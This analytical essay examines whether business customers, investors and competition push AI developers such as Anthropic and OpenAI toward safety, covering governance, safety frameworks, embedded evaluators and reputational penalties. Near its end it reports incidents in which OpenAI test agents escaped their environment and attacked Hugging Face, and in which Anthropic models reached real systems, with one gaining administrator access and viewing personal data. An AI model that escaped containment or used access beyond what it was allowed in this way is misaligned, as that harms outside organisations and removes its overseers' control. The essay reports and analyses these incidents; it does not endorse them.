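Staffing gives a rough idea of recent changes. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run models. One hundred people is about 2% of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at the time. That could still be a large addition to a small team, but the announcement did not include the number of people already doing such work.

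Computing is probably scarcer for these researchers than money for salaries. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more computing than it has. In the first half of 2026, it spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned $16.3 billion from them, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. If a safety experiment takes computers away from customers, the company forgoes, at that average, revenue of about seven times what the computers cost to run. The experiment may instead displace the training of a new model, which also delays revenue. More customer demand therefore brings in money for safety research but also makes the computers that research needs more valuable for other uses.

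### Delays and their cost

Anthropic has sometimes accepted such costs. In April 2026 it restricted access to its Mythos model, which was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June it released a version with more safeguards for general use. Amodei later estimated that holding Mythos back probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court.

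In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works and that a thief would need in order to copy it. On 30 November Amodei announced that this training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve both security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Customers could not have imposed the limit on internal use.

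Tech Trenches assumes that the prospectus and Amodei's essay describe the same delay, which seems likely. He objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it alone decides when the work is finished. He accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Better protection of model weights also serves its business, because the weights cost billions to make and a thief could sell or use them, so a purely commercial company might have made part of the same decision.

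Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that the shares were joining global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise. In any case, a delay that did so little damage to the share price is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a much longer one.

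According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It also acknowledged that it needs to keep releasing more capable models to attract customers. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such warnings are weak evidence of what will happen, though the contracts behind these ones are unusually large.

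Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, mostly for computing. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone come to about $269 billion, and Anthropic owes most of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. Amodei said early in 2026 that a company in this position could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold. Anthropic can easily afford a six-week delay, but it can meet its commitments only if customers buy much more from it. A year-long pause in which rivals released better models could threaten its survival.

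### Who could overrule a cautious decision

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It received about $79.4 billion from the public sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and planned to raise a further $26 billion from private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, promised that day that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. He argued that the money made this easier, and a company with more cash can indeed wait longer. But the sale also gave Anthropic many new owners who had paid a high price for expected growth.

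Those owners cannot outvote the seven co-founders on ordinary matters, because the founders jointly direct a single special share that carries 50.1% of those votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its board must weigh the company's social mission against shareholders' financial interests. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three.

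The trust's power is limited because all seven founders, together with a majority of the shareholders entitled to vote on the matter, can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model, the founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control. Anthropic's employees have special shares for such votes, and thezvi says the number each person holds depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. This may give more voting power to employees with less to gain personally from a high share price, though their chosen charities would still gain. thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a sound body for overseeing a company, but not one designed for AI safety.

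The founders and staff have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and employees together held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Tallarita expects the share price to fall when safety decisions hurt profits, and investors to press the company in response. The founders could ignore that pressure, since their votes protect the company from a shareholder revolt. But those votes would also prevent outsiders from stopping the founders if the founders came to care more about growth.

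The delay of Mythos is the best example of the arrangement working. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, credits the delay to the agreement between the founders and the trust, but adds that they felt ahead of their competitors at the time. A delay while Anthropic was behind, or one on which founders and trustees disagreed, would be better evidence that the arrangement works under pressure.

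### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for research

OpenAI also relies on both customers and investors. In late 2025 it expected annual recurring revenue of $20 billion by the end of the year, but its plans reportedly included a $47 billion loss in 2028, according to The Decoder. Under those plans, it would need outside capital for longer than Anthropic. It has since followed Anthropic in focusing on software developers and businesses, and postponed its own listing after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

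Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose advertising business can pay for research regardless of what AI customers want. Google has also invested about $23 billion in Anthropic. DeepMind shows that a frontier laboratory can have a safety budget without cautious AI customers, though the size of that budget then depends on the priorities of a parent company that sells many other things. This weakens the claim that frontier safety research would not have happened without business customers. The best argument for crediting Anthropic's customers is that they pay for more of this research, at a company whose founders say they would slow down for safety.

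### Whether the same money speeds up AI

Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023. It wrote that if safety research requires large models, the company has to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that excessive caution could leave careful researchers working on outdated systems. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

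Training, research and internal use took at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and serving customers took the rest. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors that using AI in its own research may advance its models' capabilities faster than it can develop matching safety measures. This warning is more than a formality, because METR found that AI accounts for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

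Amodei replies that other companies and countries would build the technology anyway. He wrote in September that holding back would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless. If a rival would otherwise take Anthropic's place, Anthropic's progress adds little danger, and its safety research is almost entirely beneficial.

Critics respond that Anthropic affects how fast other developers move. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) leads others to race too. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, argues that if a company this worried about AI still builds it, everyone else can feel entitled to build it too. Albergotti (2025), who quotes Shapira in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, believes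 that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but their sincerity would not remove the effect on rivals. OpenAI's turn towards business customers suggests that commercial success attracts imitation, although OpenAI would have had reasons to pursue those customers anyway.

The balance depends a good deal on what the customer would have done otherwise. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 36 cents of every dollar it earned on computing for training, research and internal use. If a tenth of that went to safety, a share chosen only for illustration, and spending rose in step with revenue, each extra dollar of revenue would add at least 3.6 cents to spending on computing for safety.

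If businesses spend an extra $1 billion on Claude that they would not have spent on AI at all, about $36 million more goes to safety computing and $328 million to everything else. This spending lowers risk only if a dollar of safety work removes at least nine times as much risk as a dollar of the other research adds. That could be true, because the best safety projects may be short of computing and other developers might soon have made the same advances in capability. But nobody has measured either effect.

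The result is better if the $1 billion would otherwise have gone to a rival that does as much research but spends only a twentieth of it on safety, because safety computing rises by $18 million and other research falls by the same amount. Such a switch is worthwhile even without a ratio of nine to one, at least until the rival spends more on capability to win its customers back. Cautious buyers therefore do more good by moving existing AI spending to a safer developer than by buying more AI because they feel reassured. They would also need to know which developer spends more on safety, and Anthropic's published spending figures do not allow that comparison.

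## The race-to-the-top argument

When a customer moves to a safer developer, the developer that lost the contract has a reason to become safer too. Dario Amodei calls this the race to the top, and he hoped for it when he co-founded Anthropic.

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that in a "race to the top", Anthropic tries to prove through its own conduct that a developer can act responsibly, and relies on "market-like forces" to spread its practices through the industry. Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Talented people like to work for a company with good practices, so its competitors have to match those practices to hire them. The phrase does not refer to a contest to finish safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous version.

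In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's founders, one of them argues that the more commercially successful Anthropic becomes, the more reason its competitors have to copy whatever made it successful. If safety is part of that, it spreads too, much as one carmaker's seat belts might end up in everyone's cars. The founders expect the pressure to come from regulators, people choosing where to work and, "even sometimes", customers.

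A bank's caution lowers catastrophic risk by this route only if safer agents win business, rivals copy what wins business, and what they copy makes a catastrophe less likely. Any one of these conditions can fail even if the others hold. For example, a rival that loses the bank's contract to a safer agent might cut its prices instead of making its own agent safer.

### What buyers mean by safety

Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business. Daniela Amodei, another co-founder, similarly says that customers prefer Claude because it is safer, according to *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a critic's notes on the founders' discussion. By safer, she means that it hallucinates less (states fewer falsehoods as fact) and is harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards). The critic doubts that Claude is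 safer.

Even if she is right, resistance to jailbreaks is the only one of these qualities that has much to do with catastrophe. A trick that gets a bank's chatbot to insult a customer may also get a model to help with a weapon. Fewer hallucinations help the bank, but they don't make a dangerous model easier to control.

Surveys of buyers run into the same ambiguity. A bank that ranks safety first may be thinking of leaked account numbers, and it can call safety important on a questionnaire without giving anything up. A better question would make the bank choose between an agent that processes 95% of invoices correctly and one that processes 90% but whose developer lets outsiders examine its unreleased models. If most banks chose the first agent, the kind of safety that matters here would not be winning business, however highly banks ranked safety in general. If thezvi is right that Anthropic's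 growth slowed in mid-2026 because users preferred OpenAI's Astra, many customers do choose on capability.

Safety can still matter after the sale. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay from the newsletter Clear-Eyed AI, accepts that developers hurry to fix a model when customers are upset that it is unreliable. It describes a chief executive promising fixes on a Sunday, some for the same day. Once one company finds a fix, its competitors come under pressure to find one too. But customers complain only about faults they notice, so they would not complain about a model that behaved well whenever someone was checking.

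The best evidence Amodei offers comes from recruiting. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers or the media only "sometimes" have a similar effect.

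He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim. thezvi likes the dynamic but suspects that it makes recruits seem to care more than they do. Someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, and other companies may take the praise as sincere. Still, recruits plausibly have more influence than most customers. A developer can replace one bank among thousands of business customers more easily than a leading researcher, and the researcher is more likely to understand what the practice does. If most of the pressure on companies comes from recruits, the race to the top would continue largely unchanged without cautious buyers.

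### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's own most frequent example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, the frontier safety framework it published in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

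Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. These were OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Amodei made a stronger claim in March 2025, saying in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. However, *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months. Amodei added that Anthropic sometimes follows the others.

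The order of events doesn't show that Anthropic caused the later frameworks. Dubach suggests in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators on all the companies could explain the similarity equally well. One of the founders gives this some support, describing a 2023 White House meeting at which Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the visitors, in effect, that the government was watching them. A company that expects regulation has a reason to write its own rules first, whatever its competitors do.

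Governments then asked for frameworks directly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, promised to publish them by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, apparently more in response to the deadline than to Anthropic's commercial success.

The frameworks also had a common source outside the companies. One of Anthropic's founders says he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, first discussed the idea in late 2022. They first considered a single limit past which a developer would not scale up its models until it had solved certain safety problems, then chose a series of thresholds instead. They also decided that a third party should design the policy, because companies would be less likely to adopt a competitor's. Christiano developed the concept and announced it, and Anthropic published its own version within a month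 or two. OpenAI and DeepMind may therefore have been following Christiano rather than Anthropic, though Anthropic probably still helped by showing that a developer could operate under such a policy.

Credit is hard to assign even for people who were there. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that other developers almost immediately "cloned" the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In the comments on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, someone who worked on an early team of this kind recalls that all three leading companies began such testing in the summer of 2022, and thinks the idea came from his own colleagues. Other commenters disagree about who was working where at the time.

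On balance, Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt frameworks sooner, while pressure from governments better explains why Meta followed. Neither explanation involves customers. Anthropic didn't mention them either when it described how it hoped the policy would change the industry; it referred to its own staff, other AI companies and governments.

The frameworks produced at least one safeguard against a catastrophic danger. To comply with its policy, Anthropic developed filters, called classifiers, that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated this protection in May 2025, and some other companies have built similar filters. A bank that uses an AI agent to process invoices gains little from them, because that work is unlikely to involve pathogens. The filters are therefore evidence that rivals can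 copy an important safeguard, but not that safety attracts customers.

The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appeared before such studies were finished. If a developer cannot tell whether its model has crossed its own threshold, a less careful developer can copy that threshold and decide that its own model has not crossed it.

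### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and will grade its own progress toward them. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

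Competition was one of the reasons Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

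Anthropic also argued that some safeguards were beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND judged this level of security "currently not possible" and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies. That is a good reason to involve governments, but Anthropic had originally pledged to stop in exactly this situation, when it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

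Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a race to the top among AI developers, but instead it gave up the policy's most demanding part because the others were moving ahead. Eleven months earlier, Amodei had said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well". A retreat also sets an example for other developers. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some stopped trusting AI companies' safety commitments at all. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

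None of the published reasons for the change is that customers asked for it. But customers contributed indirectly, because the competition that Anthropic blamed is largely competition for their business. They could have defended the pledge by writing it into their contracts, so that dropping it would cost Anthropic revenue. Anthropic's revenue instead grew by about 140% in the following quarter, so if any customers left over the change, the loss was too small to stand out.

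### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The race-to-the-top argument assumes that customers prefer a careful developer, but the Pentagon wanted a less restrictive one. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Dubach, a federal court issued an injunction in the dispute in March 2026.

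A buyer like this may be cautious in its own way. A military can insist on reliable software, detailed logs and strict permissions, and still want to decide what the software is for. The same is true of a bank, whose security team might object if Claude refused to analyse a virus found on the bank's computers. Enterprise caution leads buyers to restrict what an agent may do to them, but gives them no particular reason to accept a developer's restrictions on what they may do to others.

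By refusing, Anthropic risked losing a large customer and ended up in a legal fight. The designation may also have put off companies that sell to the government. Anthropic's total revenue still grew in the second quarter, so these costs are not visible there. But customers wanted more computing than Anthropic had, so it could probably sell any capacity the Pentagon did not use to someone else. A developer with idle computers would lose more money from the same refusal.

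Anthropic's public refusal may have helped it elsewhere. Amodei says recruits mention practices of this sort, and some businesses may prefer a supplier that keeps its limits under pressure. The revenue total can't separate any such gains from the effect of demand for coding tools. The theory also needs rivals to adopt the same limits, but here a rival has a financial incentive not to, because it can win a very large contract by accepting the work.

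### Outside evaluators inside the developers

The best recent evidence for the race to the top dates from September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. Their role is to check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day by pledging that OpenAI would do the same.

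The timing and the matching terms are hard to explain unless OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. But the two companies were also under the same pressure. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Amodei gave that incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was AI's growing role in building its successors. Altman said how to pace AI development had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The incident may have made OpenAI willing to promise something, and Anthropic's announcement may have determined what it promised and when.

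Anthropic started with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

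These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The information a company most wants to hide can be what an evaluator most needs, as METR found when Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind its estimate of the company's acceleration. The companies also choose their own evaluators, who therefore have some reason to stay on good terms with them.

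OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, whether they have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.

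thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi thinks that Anthropic, too, has delivered less than full employee-like access. Rivals can match a promise in a day, but the competition that made them match it doesn't ensure that they carry it out in full.

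By November OpenAI was giving a different reason for the evaluators, saying they supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies accepted independent assessment of their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI's quoted statement does not go that far, and the company had worked with outside evaluators for years. But OpenAI was under political pressure, since California had just sued it over the Hugging Face attack and what the state said were dozens of other incidents.

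Neither company said that customers had asked for embedded evaluators, but a bank could still use the evaluators' reports. Although it cannot inspect an unreleased model itself, it could refuse to buy from a developer whose evaluators lack access or are not allowed to publish. This would extend the bank's influence to internal deployment, which its own permissions and logs do not cover. The evaluators only check and report, so someone else would still have to act on a bad report.

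### Why one developer cannot set the pace

The evaluators are the first of three steps in Amodei's plan. The second is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some coordination is legally difficult. The third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it is possible and verifiable. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's reply nor Elon Musk's "Dario is right" endorsed the whole plan.

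Amodei needs coordination because a developer that slows down alone earns less. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100. If both move at the same speed, each earns 50. If only one delays its next model to make it safer, it earns 30 and its rival earns 70. Suppose also that each developer values the added safety at 5 for every developer that delays. One developer's results are then as follows:

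| | Rival delays | Rival does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| It delays | 60 | 35 |
| It does not delay | 75 | 50 |

Whatever its rival does, the developer gains 15 by not delaying. Both therefore press ahead and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both delayed. An agreement that each could trust would solve the problem. Amodei puts evaluators first because they can confirm that a competitor is keeping its side of such an agreement.

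Cautious customers could also solve it by moving business worth more than 15 to whichever developer delays alone. That is a lot to ask in a market of 100, particularly when the delayed model might be the better product. They would also have to know about the delay, and a developer can hold back a model without telling anyone.

The founders' version of the theory already included this limit, since they said that rivals would follow a company that did well on safety "without sacrificing competitiveness". Classifiers against biological weapons meet that condition because Anthropic could introduce them alone at a reasonable cost, but a long delay does not. Amodei still believes in the race to the top and sees the evaluators as part of it, but he no longer relies on it to control how fast AI advances.

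Others in the industry have reached a similar view. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which quotes him, describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. New York legislator Bores argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that a company that behaves reasonably is punished when competitors skip safety steps and reach the market first.

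### The developers that don't follow

*Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition can make AI safer, but argues that making some developers safer is different from ensuring that none acts unsafely. It calls this the adoption problem, and its main example is Meta's 17 months. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic has not claimed that competition is enough, but says the company has no phrase as catchy as "race to the top" for the regulation that is also needed. It suggests "lifting up the floor".

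Some invented numbers show why the floor can matter more than the top. Suppose that four careful developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, that a careless one has a 10% chance, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 17%

If the race to the top halves the risk at the four careful developers but doesn't change it at the fifth, careless one, the total risk falls to 13.5%. If it has no effect on the four and a law cuts the careless developer's risk to 2%, the total falls to 9.6%. The gap would be smaller if the careless developer's models were too weak to do much damage. Meta's delay would then be less worrying than a similar delay at OpenAI.

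Buyers could in principle pressure the careless developer by refusing to buy from it. But the developer can still sell to customers who care more about price, and it may not depend on business customers.

The argument has a further problem if even the leader is not safe enough. thezvi calls Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate". If so, rivals that caught up with it would still be dangerous. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he is confident or how he would find out that he was wrong.

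### Whether the example also speeds up rivals

The most serious charge against the theory is that Anthropic's founders have been speeding up the field since before the company existed. Several of them worked at OpenAI on GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. By their own account, they did this largely for safety. They wanted to forecast AI's progress so that people would take the danger seriously, and they needed more capable models for training with human feedback to work well. But any developer can also use scaling laws to see that spending more on computing is likely to pay off.

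One of Anthropic's founders recalls doubting that more AI labs would be good for the world, and arguing for a long time that the group should set up a nonprofit to do only safety research instead of a company. Dubach writes that five years after its founding, Anthropic was one of the most aggressive companies at scaling up its models.

The defence that others would have built the models anyway is probably right in the long run. It is less convincing about timing, and Amodei's own case for slowing down depends on timing. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work. If so, bringing those levels forward by a year did real harm.

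Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that a leading company can pull the others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. thezvi concludes that Anthropic could therefore influence others from second or joint first place. The disagreement is about how much influence Anthropic would lose by holding back and how much acceleration it would avoid. Amodei does not estimate either amount.

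Rivals that want to imitate Anthropic can see that its revenue is growing, but they cannot easily see how much of the growth came from its safeguards and how much from its coding agent. The coding agent is the more obvious thing to copy. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turn down why, and a cautious bank could make the role of safeguards clearer by doing the same with developers. A developer that learns it lost because it bars its evaluators from publishing can change those terms. If it hears nothing, it may assume that it lost on price.

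## What a serious incident costs a developer's reputation

If a developer's agents do enough damage to make the news, a bank can learn that the developer is unsafe without asking about its evaluators or safety budget. The bank might then switch to a rival developer's agent to process its invoices. A developer that expects many customers to react this way has a reason to prevent serious incidents, including those that start with models it uses only internally.

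Reputation here means the future business a firm would lose if its trading partners learned it was unsafe. Besides customers, those partners include investors, lenders and suppliers, who can demand better terms.

An incident causes that loss only if customers hear about it, know which developer was responsible, think it matters to them, and see at least one rival as safer. If every developer's agents caused similar trouble in the same summer, the bank would have no safer developer to switch to.

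### Penalties for fraud and pollution

Economists estimate reputational losses with event studies. They measure how much market value a firm loses when bad news breaks, compared with the rest of the market, and subtract what investors expect the firm to pay in fines, damages and cleanup. The remainder is roughly the value of the future business that investors think the firm will lose. If a $10 billion firm loses 5% of its value, or $500 million, on a day when the market is flat, and investors expect it to pay $200 million, the estimated reputational loss is $300 million.

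*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 firms that US authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, these firms lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. For every $100 of market value, they lost about $9 because false accounts had inflated their value, $3 to expected legal penalties and $25 to damaged reputation. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the expected legal penalties.

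Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters, by contrast, lost about as much market value as their legal penalties would explain. The sample covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when an allegation was first reported. Excluding cases that first became public at settlement, lost reputation made up about a fifth of the fall in value, but that share was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These figures come from a summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager.

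The cases came from a single newspaper and ended before social media, so pollution might damage a company's reputation more today. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss on average.

A British study found the same pattern within one industry, which makes it less likely that the difference comes from comparing two separate sets of firms. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied financial firms that broke the rules. British regulators announced each case only once, together with the full penalty, which made the share price reaction easier to interpret. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. An earlier version of the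 paper (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011) found that when the misconduct had harmed anyone else, news of the fine had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price.

### Why it matters who gets hurt

These results make sense because a lender that learns a firm has faked its accounts has to worry about its own loan, while a customer that learns a chemical company has polluted a river still gets the same chemicals. In the fraud study, Karpoff and colleagues also found larger reputational losses among firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten promises that the parties trust each other to keep.

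Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders, and the studies suggest that customers would not punish a developer much for putting outsiders at risk. Reputation therefore doesn't remove the externality problem. A VoxEU column by the British study's team concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because the market penalizes such harm so little.

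There is good reason to expect AI to be different. A chemical company's pollution is weak evidence about the quality of its products, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers may run on the same model as a bank's invoice agent. The bank could reasonably conclude that its own systems are at risk. If customers reason this way, harm to an outsider would damage a developer's reputation nearly as much as harm to a customer. Several events in 2026 gave customers reason to think this way.

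### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. OpenAI then admitted responsibility (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 21 July 2026). METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

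According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), Hugging Face asked OpenAI to compensate it with full records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. The $100 million is less than OpenAI earned in an average day that quarter, so even paying in full would have been a small penalty.

According to NDTV's account of Anthropic's prospectus, four models reached real computer systems during security tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed its settings and viewed an individual's personal data. Anthropic notified those affected and said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

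Customers could therefore know what had happened and who was responsible. But they knew about the OpenAI attack partly because an outside victim had noticed it. If an agent misbehaves entirely within its developer's network, outsiders may never find out, so the developer has less to fear from its customers. A large reputational penalty would also give the developer a stronger motive to hide such an incident, which would leave regulators and other developers less prepared for the next one. Embedded evaluators make incidents harder to hide if they can publish what they find.

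Fear for its reputation also failed to make OpenAI stop a risky evaluation in time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May but let the evaluation continue. Stopping it would have been far less disruptive than delaying a product. The staff involved may not have foreseen that the problem could end in an attack on a real company, and a penalty can't deter people from causing harm they don't foresee.

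### What customers did next

Neither company had publicly traded shares in July, so an event study of the attack isn't possible. The nearest substitute is payment data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and handles invoices for American businesses. The table shows the percentage of businesses in Ramp's data that paid each developer. June's figures are from Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), July's from *Cracks in the AI thesis* and September's from *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. August's figures are September's minus the monthly change that Ramp reported for September.

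| Month in 2026 | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | about 39.5% | about 43.6% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% |

OpenAI's share fell about 0.2 percentage points in August, the first full month after the disclosure. Even if the attack caused the whole drop, OpenAI lost about one business in 500, and its share rose five times as much in September. Its share had also fallen 0.1 points in June, before the attack, so the August drop may be normal variation.

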